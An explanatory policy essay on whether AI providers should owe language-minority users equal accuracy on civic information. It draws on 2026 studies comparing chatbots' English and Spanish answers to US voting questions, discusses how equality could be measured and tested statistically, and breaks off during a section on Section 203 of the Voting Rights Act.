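# Should AI Providers Owe Language Minorities Equal Accuracy on Civic Information?

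## Language minorities, civic information and how chatbots answer questions about it

People now ask chatbots about voting and public services. Chatbots can reply in Spanish, Vietnamese, Somali and many other languages, but not equally well in all of them. Election offices and public agencies have long had legal duties toward residents who do not speak the majority language, while the companies that build chatbots mostly have none. Deciding whether these companies should have such a duty, and whether it should extend to equal accuracy in every language, involves questions of law, measurement and how the software works.

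### A mail ballot in Minnesota

Suppose a voter in Minneapolis asks a chatbot "¿Puedo votar por correo?" (Can I vote by mail?). The short answer is yes. Any eligible voter in Minnesota may vote by absentee ballot, as Chief Justice Hudson (2026) noted in an August ruling, *Minnesota Alliance for Retired Americans Educational Fund vs. Steve Simon*. But the voter also needs to know the steps for getting her ballot counted. She has to apply for the ballot, give a driver's license, state ID or partial Social Security number if she has one, and write the same number on the return envelope. A witness has to see the blank ballot and then sign that envelope. Under Minnesota Rules' *Instructions to Absent Voter* (2026), the witness may be any US citizen aged 18 or over, including a spouse or relative, or a notary or another person with authority to administer oaths. A voter who has not registered must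 also enclose a registration application and show the witness proof of address.

For the 2026 primary, mailed ballots had to arrive by 8 p.m. on Election Day and hand-delivered ones by 5 p.m., according to the Minnesota Secretary of State's *Voting in the Primary Election Begins June 26*. About 150,000 Minnesotans live in precincts that vote by mail, and those who are registered get a ballot without applying.

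Officials reject a signature envelope that fails the requirements, so an answer that leaves out the witness can lead to a rejected ballot even if everything it says is true. An outdated answer can make voting by mail seem harder than it is. Minnesota used to require the witness to be a registered Minnesota voter or a notary. In 2024, the legislature widened the rule for elections whose absentee period began in 2025 or later. A voter can still safely follow the old rule, since a registered voter is still a valid witness. But if the only other adults in her home are citizens who never registered, she may look for a notary unnecessarily or conclude that she cannot vote by mail.

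*Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), a study for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, documented such failures in June 2026. It put the mail-voting question to six chatbots, in English and Spanish, for each of ten states. In Spanish, neither Meta's Muse Spark nor DeepSeek V4 Pro gave a complete answer for Minnesota. When the six models were asked in both languages what documents a Minnesota absentee applicant needs, 7 of their 12 answers were outdated or wrong, often because of the old witness rule. Across all the ordinary voter questions in the study, the share of accurate and complete answers was 16 percentage points lower in Spanish than in English.

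A complete answer here is one that is correct and current and includes every step or exception the person needs to act. Correctness alone is a much easier test. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) collected 402 responses from ChatGPT and Google's AI search feature in early 2026 and found no verifiable factual errors. Yet ChatGPT mentioned the state's election website in only 39.4% of its answers, and its lists of candidates for governor were incomplete 88.9% of the time. The absence of errors contrasts with the Minnesota results, but the two studies asked different kinds of questions. States United mostly asked basic questions in three states, such as when the primary is. De la Fuente and her co-authors chose states partly because their rules had changed or were in litigation, and many of the study's questions depended on exceptions.

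### The people and the information

A language minority is, broadly, a group of people whose main language is not the majority language where they live. The US Voting Rights Act uses a narrower definition. The Justice Department's *Language Minority Citizens* explains that the act's language provisions cover Spanish, Asian, Native American and Alaskan Native language groups, which Congress chose because of their history of exclusion from politics. None of these groups includes Somali speakers. That is a large omission in Minnesota, where Somali is one of the three most common languages after English. The Minnesota Secretary of State supplies every polling place with voting instructions in Somali, Spanish and Hmong.

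A person has limited English proficiency (LEP) if she speaks, reads, writes or understands English less than very well. Many members of language minorities are fluent in English and can switch languages when a Spanish answer looks thin. People with LEP often cannot, nor can they easily check a Spanish answer against an English source. The Census Bureau's American Community Survey asks only about spoken English, and by that measure more than 25 million people in the United States have LEP. Well over half of them speak Spanish, and far fewer speak Chinese or Vietnamese. The count includes noncitizens and children aged five and over, so the number who could vote is considerably smaller, but the full count is the relevant one for schools, clinics and benefits offices.

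National totals also don't show how much the need varies from place to place. Under Minnesota law, as published by the state's Revisor of Statutes, officials designate a census tract a "language minority district" once 3% of its population speaks English less than very well.

Civic information means the facts a person needs to vote or use a public service: deadlines, eligibility rules, documents and places. Much of it is dull, local and short-lived, which makes it about the hardest kind of information for a chatbot to get right. The think tank Demos (2024) traces language barriers to voting in the United States back through English-only ballots and literacy tests. A missing instruction in Spanish is therefore connected to a history of exclusion from voting, unlike an error such as a wrong restaurant recommendation.

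### How a chatbot produces an answer

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program whose behavior depends on billions of numerical settings called weights. During training, the developer has the model repeatedly predict the next fragment of text in an enormous collection of documents and adjusts the weights to improve the predictions. Further training on sample conversations makes the model useful as an assistant. Unlike a database, the model has no entry for Minnesota's witness rule that an engineer could correct on the day the law changes.

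The training documents also stop at a certain date, the model's cutoff. If the cutoff is in early 2024, they cannot include Minnesota's new rule. A later cutoff helps only to a degree, because the old rule had years to spread through voter guides, news stories and county leaflets, and the new one has had little time. The June 2026 tests show signs of this problem, with DeepSeek's model giving dates from the 2024 election 15 times and treating the current election cycle as 2025 in 36 responses.

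When the voter sends her question, the software around the model adds standing instructions (the "system prompt") and sometimes her location, earlier messages or stored facts about her. The system can then answer from the model's weights or look something up first. In many products, the model itself chooses whether to search, and if so it produces a search request that the surrounding software carries out.

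Whether a chatbot searches the web seems to matter a good deal. De la Fuente and colleagues switched web search on for every model they tested, but some answers to ordinary voter questions still had no citations, probably because the model hadn't searched. Only a third of these uncited answers were complete, and fewer than one in ten of those in Spanish were. On a separate set of questions containing misleading claims about elections, about one in six Spanish answers had no linked sources, compared with roughly 3% of English ones. If models also search less often when ordinary questions are in Spanish, part of the gap between the languages arises before the model starts writing its answer.

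If the system does search, it sends a query to a search engine and gives the model text from some of the results along with the question, a process called retrieval. This lets the model use information from after its cutoff, but the answer then depends on which pages turn up, and for a Spanish query in Minnesota some of those pages are bad. Hennepin County's *Vote anticipadamente por correo* (2022), a checklist from the county that contains Minneapolis, lists the witness as a registered voter or a notary, which was right in 2022 but is now out of date. Current official material can mislead too. On the 2026 Spanish application form from the Minnesota Secretary of State (2026), ballots must "enviarse" by Election Day to count. This would naturally be read as "be sent", but the rule is that ballots must arrive by then. A chatbot that repeated the form's wording could lead a voter to post her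 ballot too late.

The pattern of errors gives some idea of whether they come from the pages or the model. Arizona shortened the deadline for fixing a mismatched signature on a mail ballot from five business days to five calendar days, and every model except Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash gave the old deadline. De la Fuente and her co-authors attribute this to a lack of current data that is easy to find. In Ohio, the share of accurate answers ranged from 83% for the best model to 30% for the worst, so the errors there seem to come more from the models.

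In the last step, generation, the model writes its answer piece by piece in the language of the question, even if the pages it retrieved are in English. Usually there is no separate translation stage and no translator to check the result, so the model chooses the facts and the Spanish words together and can get either wrong. Some Spanish answers in the study blurred the difference between a polling place and a county election office, apparently because of literal translation. Answers can also omit facts that the system supplies when asked directly. Utah asks mail voters for a four-digit identification number, but a ballot without it still counts in 2026 if the signature is verified. When the researchers asked about the number directly, 10 of 12 answers mentioned the signature check. Of 36 answers to broader questions about mail voting, only 9 mentioned the number, and only 4 of those explained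 that a ballot without it could still count.

Answers also vary by chance, because models usually pick each next word at random from the likely ones, weighted by probability. The same question can get a complete answer one time and an incomplete one the next. The study asked each model each question only once per language, so a single bad answer is weak evidence of how that model performs in general.

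### Who is behind the answer

An AI provider is a company, such as OpenAI with ChatGPT, that develops a large language model and offers it to the public, directly or through others. A deployer is an agency or business that builds someone else's model into its own service, such as a county that puts an assistant on its election website. One company can be both, as with Google, which develops Gemini and puts AI summaries at the top of its search results.

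The voter may not be able to tell which of them she is dealing with. The Las Vegas Sun's *AI doesn't have all the answers*, an account of an early test in 2024, pointed out that the same underlying models serve chatbots, search engines and office software. That test and most of the 2026 one used the interfaces that providers sell to developers. Answers there can differ from those in the consumer app, where providers may add their own instructions, filters and election safeguards.

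Control over an answer is split in the same way. The provider chooses the training data and decides how much to test the model in Spanish. A deployer can write the system prompt, restrict retrieval to its own documents, or leave out languages it has not checked. Some decisions lie outside the model. Around February 2, 2026, midway through States United's tests, Google began to replace its written summaries for election questions with lists of links. Before the change, 55.6% of the summaries mentioned an official state election site. Afterwards no response did, because the responses no longer included written text. Anthropic shows a banner next to election questions that sends users to TurboVote, a nonpartisan voter information service, regardless of what its model, Claude, has written.

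If a chatbot gives our Minneapolis voter the old witness rule, the cause could be the provider's model, a deployer's outdated document or the county's 2022 leaflet. Any legal duty has to apply to one or more of these three parties.

### How many people ask

A February 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 people found that about half of US adults (49%) use chatbots and roughly a quarter use them every day (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, *Americans and AI 2026*, 2026). In the same survey, 42% of adults used chatbots to search for information and 13% used them for news (Pew Research Center, *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*, 2026). Six in ten read the AI summaries above their search results. That last group probably matters most for civic questions, because someone who types such a question into a search engine may get an AI answer without choosing to consult a chatbot.

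Deliberate use for politics is rarer. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (caucusai, 2026), a May 2026 poll of 1,892 registered voters, found that 15% were likely to use a chatbot to learn about candidates, including 21% of voters of color and 12% of white voters. *Views on AI in elections* (Verasight, 2026), an April poll of 1,000 adults, found that about 56% never use chatbots to inform themselves about politics. Neither figure directly measures how many people ask chatbots about civic procedures. Learning about a candidate is different from finding out who may witness a ballot, and someone who would never ask a chatbot about politics might well ask it about a deadline.

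There is even less evidence about people with LEP. Gottfried and colleagues estimated that 49% of Hispanic adults and 70% of Asian adults use chatbots, but many Hispanic adults speak English very well, and the Asian figure represents only English speakers. Pew interviewed in English and Spanish, so a person who speaks only Vietnamese or Somali could not take part. None of these surveys reports how many people with LEP ask chatbots civic questions, or in which language.

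### The question in plain terms

The Minneapolis voter could have taken her question to the county instead. Minnesota Statutes' *Voting Instructions and Sample Ballots in Languages Other Than English* (2023), which the legislature amended the following year, required election officials to hire a certified translator for these materials. Elsewhere in the country, Section 203 of the Voting Rights Act also requires election offices to provide accurate translations and spoken help where enough voters belong to a language minority. The company whose chatbot she asked may have no comparable obligation, even if its Spanish answer is the only one she sees.

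## How accuracy differs by language, and how equality could be measured

On September 3, 2026, de la Fuente and colleagues published the most thorough comparison of languages so far, for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD). Voting is the only public service it covers, and Spanish is the only minority language. Most of the other evidence comes from tests built for other purposes and often run on small or old models.

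### English and Spanish answers in June 2026

The researchers wrote 15 ordinary voter questions for each of ten states: Arizona, Colorado, Georgia, Michigan, Minnesota, North Carolina, Ohio, Pennsylvania, Texas and Utah. Seven covered standard topics, such as whether someone else can return a voter's ballot, and the other eight covered the state's own rules or recent changes to them. Each state also got five leading questions built on false or misleading claims, for example that noncitizens vote without getting caught. Six models answered every question once in English and once in Spanish, giving 2,400 answers, 1,800 of them to ordinary questions. The models were the defaults in June for people without a subscription: OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, xAI's Grok 4.3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark.

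For each ordinary question, the team compiled a reference answer from official sources, with the deadlines, exceptions and pending changes a voter would need. A language model flagged possible omissions and errors, and seven analysts then gave each answer one of four grades (a separate code covered refusals):

- Accurate and complete: the answer is current, correct and complete for what the question asks.
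- Incomplete or ambiguous: the core of the answer is right, but a voter who follows it could still have her ballot rejected, miss a deadline or get turned away.
- Outdated: the answer presents dates from an earlier election, or a rule that has recently changed, as current.
- Inaccurate: the answer contradicts the reference, treats a conditional outcome as automatic, or invents a requirement, deadline, document or contact.

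In English, 71% of the answers got the top grade, compared with 55% in Spanish. The study gives the gap as 14 points in one place, but this looks like a mistake. The difference between 71 and 55 is 16, the six models' English scores do average 71, and, according to ISD (2026), de la Fuente told NBC News that the average gap was 16.

| Model | English (%) | Spanish (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
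| GPT-5.5 | 89.3 | 82 | 7.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 84 | under 64 | over 20 |
| Grok 4.3 | 66 | about 56 | about 10 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 64 | about 50 | about 14 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 62.7 | 40 | 22.7 |
| Muse Spark | 61.3 | 38 | 23.3 |

For Gemini, Grok and Sonnet, de la Fuente and colleagues give the English score and how far it fell in Spanish, so the Spanish scores above come from subtraction. DeepSeek's English score appears as both 63% and 64% in the study. Its average over the two languages was 51.3%, which implies an English score of 62.7%.

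Every model did worse in Spanish than in English, but the models also differed a lot. GPT-5.5 did better in Spanish than four of the other five models did in English. So for a Spanish speaker who is free to choose, the chatbot matters more than the language.

Incomplete or ambiguous answers accounted for roughly 64% of the decline, or about ten of the 16 points. The share of outdated or inaccurate answers rose less, from 12% to 18%. The incomplete answers typically left out a deadline, the option of casting a provisional ballot (one that officials set aside until they confirm the voter is eligible), or some of the accepted forms of ID. Answers were particularly poor when the question was whether the voter can vote by mail, which is what our Minneapolis voter asked. Only 42% of the Spanish answers to it were complete, 35 points fewer than in English. Muse Spark gave a complete Spanish answer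 only for Arizona, and DeepSeek only for Colorado and Michigan.

Differences in length or sources don't explain the gap between English and Spanish accuracy. The Spanish answers were at least as long as the English ones, and the models cited much the same mix of sources in both languages. Spanish answers were not clearly better in states where more people speak Spanish. The gap also appeared in states whose rules the models handled well in English. Pennsylvania had the best English score, 82%, but only 57% in Spanish. Minnesota had the widest gap, with 77% in English and 50% in Spanish. Answers without any citation were more likely to fail, especially in Spanish.

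On the leading questions, the gap nearly disappeared. The models refuted the false or misleading claim in 91% of English answers and 89% of Spanish ones, and endorsed it in 4 of 300 English answers and 7 of 300 Spanish ones. Muse Spark, the weakest model on ordinary questions, refuted more claims in Spanish (82%) than in English (76%). De la Fuente and her co-authors suspect that the models rely on years of news coverage and fact-checks of famous fraud stories. The models did less well on vaguer worries, and five of the six failed to refute a claim about "ballot harvesting" (collecting other people's ballots) in North Carolina. The Spanish refutations were also a little less useful, since 69% of them sent the user to an official source, against 81% in English. The models can evidently discuss American elections in Spanish, but their Spanish answers leave out procedural detail.

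The researchers ran each question only once, so chance affects these figures. The same model sometimes got a point right in one answer and wrong in another. The researchers typed the questions for Muse Spark into Meta's own chatbot instead of using a developer interface, so its scores are not strictly comparable with the rest. They also asked no follow-up questions, as a real voter might. Because they picked difficult states, the error rates are probably higher than a national average would be. But the gap between languages might not be smaller in easier states, since it was wider than average in Pennsylvania and Minnesota, where the English answers were good.

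Graders may also be stricter in one language than another. To check for this, analysts reread, side by side, all 300 answers to the 25 questions on which the English and Spanish grades differed most. This could remove differences caused by uneven grading but could not reveal real ones that the first grading missed, so if it changed the measured gap at all, it probably made it smaller.

### Earlier and later election tests

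Spanish answers were less accurate in 2024 too. Proof News' *AI Models Falter Answering Election Questions in Spanish* describes a test run by the fact-checking group Factchequeado and the AI Democracy Projects, a collaboration between Proof News and a lab at the Institute for Advanced Study. They gave five models 25 questions that an Arizona voter might ask, in both English and Spanish. Fact-checkers found inaccurate information in 52% of the Spanish answers and 43% of the English ones. A summary box on the same page gives half and 40%, but 52% and 43% are consistent with the article's overall rate of 48%, and Fortune (2024) also reported "more than half" and 43%.

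Some of the 2024 failures were cruder than those of 2026. Arizona has "federal only" voters, who can vote only in federal elections because they have not provided adequate proof of citizenship. When asked about the term in Spanish, Meta's Llama 3 described voting in Mexico. Claude suggested contacting the authorities in the user's "country or region" and gave Mexico and Venezuela as examples. The 2024 test had only 125 answers per language, so the nine-point difference has a margin of error of about 12 points and, on its own, could be chance. The test also counted broken links as inaccuracies, which the 2026 grading did not, so the two studies do not establish a trend.

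Anthropic's *Multilingual support* now lists Sonnet 5.5, a successor to the Sonnet 4.6 tested in ISD's 2026 study, but nobody appears to have repeated the study's English–Spanish comparison on newer models. The closest thing to a retest came in October 2026, when the Dewey Square Group tested seven chatbots for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. McQue (2026) reported the test for NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. Bot Mutiny's summary of the results, *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), reports that 13.9% of answers about voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate, and that accuracy depended more on the chatbot than on the question. Claude's answers to voting questions were wrong or outdated one time in three, and ChatGPT's one time in ten. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the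 findings. The overall rate is close to the 12% that ISD found in English, which gives little reason to think the problem had gone away by the election, but these figures compare chatbots rather than languages.

Measured accuracy is higher on easier questions. States United found factual errors in 7% to 8% of answers in its first round of testing, in autumn 2025, and no errors in its early 2026 round.

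### Other languages and other public services

Researchers do not seem to have published a test of voting answers on anything like ISD's scale in the other languages that American election offices have to handle, such as Chinese, Vietnamese, Navajo and Somali. De la Fuente and her co-authors expect similar gaps in other languages, but this is a deduction. Accuracy in most of these languages is probably lower than in Spanish, because far more Spanish text exists for models to learn from.

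European research has focused more on chatbots' safeguards than on their answers. *DSA, AIA, and LLMs* (2025), a study of chatbots during the 2024 elections, found that Google's Gemini blocked or moderated election questions consistently, while ChatGPT hardly did so at all. Microsoft's Copilot did so significantly better in English than in German or Dutch. AlgorithmWatch's *Large Language Models Continue To Be Unreliable Concerning Elections* reports that the organization's research led to a substantial improvement in Copilot's German safeguards before the 2024 German state elections. The same researchers had trouble getting enough data to study other chatbots properly.

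There is even less evidence on public services. Rutgers University researchers audited the websites through which 56 US states and territories offer food benefits. They conclude in *Advancing Language Equity in Chatbot Design for New Jersey's Public Services* (New Jersey State Policy Lab, 2026) that existing chatbots handle subtle eligibility questions poorly and perform inconsistently in Spanish. The agencies deploy these chatbots under their own names.

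Large tests of AI models on government information usually cover only one language. *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (2026) contains 22,066 questions and answers drawn from the UK government's website. *Healthy LLMs?* (2025) used English-language British public health guidance and warns that its results may not hold in other languages. *From Values to Benchmarks* (2026) tested more than 30 models in Dutch so that the City of Amsterdam and other public bodies could choose between them, but it doesn't show whether a resident would have received more accurate answers in English.

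The closest thing to a comparison across many languages on high-stakes questions comes from medicine. *HealMed* (2026) tested models on medical questions in English and in translation into eight other languages, and average accuracy was lower in all eight than in English. The choice of model also mattered more in Swahili and Zulu than in English. The middle half of the models' scores spanned 8.5 percentage points in English, 24.9 in Swahili and 44.4 in Zulu. The leading proprietary models still averaged 79% to 84% in Thai, Swahili and Zulu, while no open-source or specialized medical model scored above 60%.

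### What general benchmarks add

Providers' own figures suggest that the accuracy gap between languages is nearly closed, at least for Spanish. Anthropic publishes scores on Global-MMLU, a translated set of exam questions, as a percentage of each model's English score. Its current models reach 98.1% to 99.8% in Spanish, 96.6% to 99.4% in Hindi, and 95.4% to 99.2% in Bengali. Even in Yoruba, a West African language with far less digital text, the best model reaches 98.5%, though the smallest reaches only 87.0%.

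On ISD's voter questions, Sonnet 4.6's Spanish score was about 78% of its English score (50 divided by 64). On the exam, the Spanish score of its successor, Sonnet 5.5, is 99.0% of its English score. Some of the improvement may be real, since the models differ, but the tests also require different skills. Exam questions have stable answers that the model may have learned in any language, while answering a voter's question requires finding this year's rule and including the witness requirement.

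Other research supports the idea that exam scores understate the gap between languages. *Multi-lingual Functional Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Raji and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) compared ordinary benchmarks with tests of whether a model follows precise instructions. For one small model, Qwen3-8B, the gap between its best and worst language among English, French and Spanish was 3 to 5 points on two standard benchmarks and 31 points on the instruction-following test. On mathematics, however, the same model's gap was larger on the standard test.

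*OmnilingualGAIA2* (Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, tested tasks closer to what a chatbot does when it searches. It ran seven systems, including leading commercial ones, in English and ten other languages on translated multi-step tasks that use tools such as email and a calendar. Every system did worse outside English, by 8.8 to 18.4 points, and larger models in the same family did not close the gap.

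Caciolai and her co-authors attribute 55% of the gap to the systems, 35% to defects in the translated tasks, and 10% to the automatic grader. Some translations, for instance, dropped the detail that made only one answer correct. A careless multilingual test can therefore create a good part of the gap it measures. This problem is likely to be smaller in ISD's Spanish test, which used short questions and human graders, but any legal test in 20 languages would have to deal with it.

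English is not always the strongest language, either. In *Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages to equal degrees*, Moskvina, Montero and colleagues (2026) gave three models short puzzles such as "John deceived Mary and Lucy was deceived by Mary", then asked whether Mary deceived Lucy. All three scored higher in Spanish than in English, GPT-4o by 12 points. None scored above 59% in Japanese. These models are older than the ones ISD tested, but newer models can probably still read Spanish, so poor comprehension is an unlikely reason for the missing deadlines.

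Models can lack even basic competence in languages with little digital text. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) had models translate text through sequences of languages and back. Gemini 3 Flash averaged 91.0 on sequences of widely used languages and 75.4 on African and South American ones, where the next-best model scored 43.7. Small models can fail even in languages with much more text. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (2026), the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, fell from 80% in English to 18% in Romanian. But most of the claims in that test were false, so a model could score higher in one language just by answering "refuted" more readily, and the drop is weak evidence of a difference in understanding.

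For most languages, no accuracy figures exist. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes in *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) that existing evaluations largely leave these languages out. In the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments of February 2026, the signatories recognized a need to develop tests for under-represented languages, a much earlier step than running those tests on voting rules.

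### Three ways to define equality

A legislature that wanted to make equal accuracy a duty would have to choose what to compare. Let E be the share of answers in English that are accurate and complete, and L the share in another language.

**Equal accuracy** limits the distance between the two. As a difference, the rule is

E − L ≤ t

where t is the tolerance in percentage points. As a ratio, it is

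L ÷ E ≥ r

where r might be 0.9, meaning that the other language must reach at least 90% of the English score. Both versions are one-sided, so a provider whose Spanish answers beat its English ones would comply.

By ISD's figures, no model meets a 5-point tolerance. GPT-5.5 meets a 10-point tolerance, and Grok is right at that limit. Only GPT-5.5, at 0.92, meets a minimum ratio of 0.9. Muse Spark has the lowest ratio, at 0.62.

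The ratio can rank models differently depending on whether one counts successes or failures. GPT-5.5 fell short on 16 of 150 questions in English and 27 in Spanish, so its failures rose by a factor of 1.7. Muse Spark's rose from 58 to 93, a factor of 1.6. GPT-5.5 is therefore slightly less equal when measured by failures, though it is easily the more equal of the two when measured by successes, and its Spanish answers are more than twice as likely to be complete as Muse Spark's. A difference in percentage points is the same size either way, so it is probably the safer measure.

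**An accuracy floor** ignores English and sets a minimum, f, for every supported language:

L ≥ f

With a floor of 80%, GPT-5.5 would again be the only model to pass in Spanish. The two standards rank some lower-scoring models differently. Gemini's gap is about twice as wide as Grok's, so Grok does better under an equality rule. But Gemini gives a complete Spanish answer more than 60% of the time, compared with about 56% for Grok, so a Spanish speaker is better off with Gemini.

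The main weakness of equal accuracy as a formula is that it considers only the gap between E and L, which a provider can close by lowering E as well as by raising L. If OpenAI let GPT-5.5's English score fall to 82%, matching its Spanish score, the gap would be zero. Eleven more English speakers in every 150 would get a deficient answer, and no Spanish speaker would get a better one. Philosophers call this leveling down. A provider could also reach equality by refusing to answer voting questions in any language, or by showing only links. A small gap can also accompany lower scores without any deliberate leveling down. In the tests by Caciolai and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest gap of the seven systems, but the lowest scores of the three leading commercial ones, in English and in the other languages.

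A legislature could block leveling down by requiring that E not fall below its earlier level, or by applying the floor to English as well. Because the floor applies only to "every supported language", a provider that scores 40% in Somali can comply by taking Somali off the list, even if the chatbot still answers in Somali. A floor also permits any gap above it. Scores of 98% in English and 80% in Spanish would satisfy an 80% floor, but an English speaker would get a deficient answer one time in 50 and a Spanish speaker one time in five.

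**Equal rates of harmful error** would count only the failures that could cost someone a vote or a benefit. With H for the share of such answers, the rule is

H(L) − H(E) ≤ t

Grading harm separately focuses on the errors that matter. An answer that omits a helpful phone number and one that gives the wrong election day both miss the top grade, but only the wrong day is likely to keep somebody from voting. In an earlier AI Democracy Projects test, in January 2024, expert raters scored English answers for harmfulness as well as accuracy, completeness and bias (Institute for Advanced Study, 2024). Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* reports that they found about half of the answers inaccurate and more than a third incomplete or harmful. In the October 2026 test, Bot Mutiny reports, 13.9% of answers were outdated or wrong. Fewer than half of those, or 5.9% of all answers, could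 mislead a voter into something like missing a deadline.

It is hard to decide which errors count as harmful. De la Fuente and her co-authors describe outdated and inaccurate answers as the ones that could meaningfully mislead a voter. By that standard, the rate of harmful error is 12% in English and 18% in Spanish, a gap of 6 points. Yet they define an incomplete answer as one that could lead to a rejected ballot or a missed deadline, which sounds just as harmful. If incomplete answers also count, the rates are 29% and 45%, and the gap is back to 16 points. Omission is the main way Spanish answers fail, so a harm standard that ignores omissions would miss most of the inequality. Graders would have to judge how severe each omission is, which would be slow because of the small differences between states.

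Each of the three standards also needs a rule for counting cases where a chatbot gives no answer. *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a Washington Post test of 3,000 AI-written voter guides. The chatbots failed to find the congressional district for an exact address in 48% of cases, and when they did name a district, it was wrong 22% of the time. The article's subheading gives a "nearly 48-percent error rate". The rate is about 11% if only wrong districts count as errors, and about 59% if every guide without the right district does. A regulator's choice among these measures would determine whether a chatbot that declines to answer more often in Spanish than in English looks better or worse in Spanish.

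### How many questions a test needs

Suppose a regulator settled on equal accuracy with no tolerance at all, and wanted to know whether GPT-5.5 had broken the rule. It scored 89.3% in English and 82% in Spanish, on 150 questions each. That is a gap of 7.3 points, but 150 questions are only a sample of what voters might ask, and another 150 would give a somewhat different result. If the two sets of answers are independent samples of size n, the 95% margin of error is

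1.96 × √[E(1 − E)/n + L(1 − L)/n]

which here is about 8 points. The true gap could plausibly be anywhere from slightly below zero to 15 points, so it could be chance. The same goes for Grok, with a gap of 10 points and a margin of 11. The gaps for Muse Spark, DeepSeek and Gemini are too large to explain that way. Nor is the overall 16-point gap likely to be luck, since all six models fell in the same direction.

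Small gaps take far more questions. Say that a model's true score is 70% in English and 65% in Spanish, and that the regulator wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The number of questions needed in each language is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.70 × 0.30 + 0.65 × 0.35] ÷ 0.05²

or roughly 1,370. That is about nine times as many as each model answered in the ISD study. *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* is proof that a test set can be much bigger than this, but somebody has to grade the answers, in every language, and the reference answers go out of date whenever a legislature meets.

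The effect of a small test depends on who has the burden of proof. If a regulator must prove that a gap exists, a small test favors the provider, because hardly any gaps will be distinguishable from noise. If the provider must prove that its gap is within the tolerance, a small test may be too imprecise to do so. GPT-5.5's measured gap is under 10 points, but its plausible range extends to 15, so OpenAI could not use these 150 questions to show compliance with a 10-point limit. Putting the burden on the provider would at least give it a reason to pay for more questions.

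There are cheaper ways to get precision than writing 1,370 questions. One is to use the fact that the questions come in pairs. ISD asked the same things in both languages, and a question that is hard in English is likely to be hard in Spanish. Treating the answers as independent throws that information away. A paired analysis looks only at the questions where the two languages disagree. Let b be the share answered completely only in English and c the share answered completely only in Spanish. The gap is still b − c, but its margin of error becomes

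1.96 × √[(b + c − (b − c)²)/n]

Suppose GPT-5.5 gave a complete answer only in English to 15 questions and only in Spanish to 4. These numbers are invented but fit its actual scores. The margin would drop from 8 points to less than 6, and a gap of 7.3 would no longer be easy to dismiss as chance. If the numbers were 27 and 16, which also fit, the margin would be 8.5 and pairing would gain nothing. The benefit depends on how often the model gets the same question right in both languages or wrong in both. In the example of 70% against 65%, if results differed between the languages on 15% of questions, about 460 pairs could replace 1,370 independent questions per language. ISD offers its graded answers to researchers on request, so they could do the paired calculation for all six models now.

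Repeated runs reduce a different source of noise, which is that a chatbot's answer varies from one attempt to the next. A single run can make a question look like a failure when the model gets it right nine times out of ten. Asking each question several times and averaging the results gives a better estimate for that question. Moskvina and colleagues ran each model 40 times per language, so they could report how stable the answers were as well as how often they were right. Repetition can't make up for a narrow set of questions, though. Running 150 questions ten times gives a precise estimate of accuracy on those 150, but doesn't show the regulator how the model would do on other questions.

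The score also depends on how the runs are combined. The Meta team's main score counts a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeds, which may suit someone measuring what a system is capable of. But a voter usually asks once and acts on the answer, so the average over single attempts is the relevant number for her.

Testing more languages produces more false alarms. If a regulator tested 20 languages in which a model was exactly as accurate as in English, and flagged every difference that passed the usual 5% threshold in either direction, it should expect about one false alarm per model. A stricter threshold would prevent this but require even more questions. Automated grading would cut the cost, and it seems to work in some languages. Caciolai and colleagues compared their automatic grader with human judgments in ten languages, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement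 expected by chance. On the answers that needed a language model to judge them, agreement ranged from 0.97 in English and Mandarin to 0.89 in Turkish. The study did not include Hmong or Navajo.

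## What Section 203 of the Voting Rights Act requires of election offices

Since 1975, Section 203 of the Voting Rights Act has required many American election offices to give voters the same information in a minority language that they give in English. The requirement applies to covered jurisdictions, which are states, counties or towns whose populations meet certain thresholds in the act. It is simpler than an accuracy standard, since no American election office has to prove that the accuracy of its Spanish information is within five points of that of its English information.

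### Why Congress added the language provisions

Congress passed the original act in 1965 to end the exclusion of Black voters, which *The Voting Rights Act* (Garrett, 2023) traces to the end of Reconstruction. Ten years later, Congress found that English-only elections were also excluding language minorities, largely because state and local governments had given them an unequal education. As a result, many could not read English well and few voted. Congress concluded that they had been "effectively excluded from participation in the electoral process", a phrase the Justice Department still quotes.

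This argument concerns responsibility as well as need. A state that educated some of its citizens badly should not then require them to know English in order to vote. The argument helps explain why the duty falls on governments and why the act protects only some groups. It fits AI providers poorly because companies such as OpenAI were not responsible for that schooling, so a duty for them would need some other basis.

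Congress has never made Section 203 permanent. It extended the language provisions in 1982, 1992 and 2006, according to eCFR's *Effective date; list of covered jurisdictions*. United States Code's *Enforcement of Voting Rights* (2023) records Congress's 2006 finding that 40 years had not been enough to undo nearly a century of disregard for the Fifteenth Amendment. The current extension ends on August 5, 2032. Section 2 of the act, a nationwide ban on discriminatory voting rules, has no end date.

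### Who counts, and how many it takes

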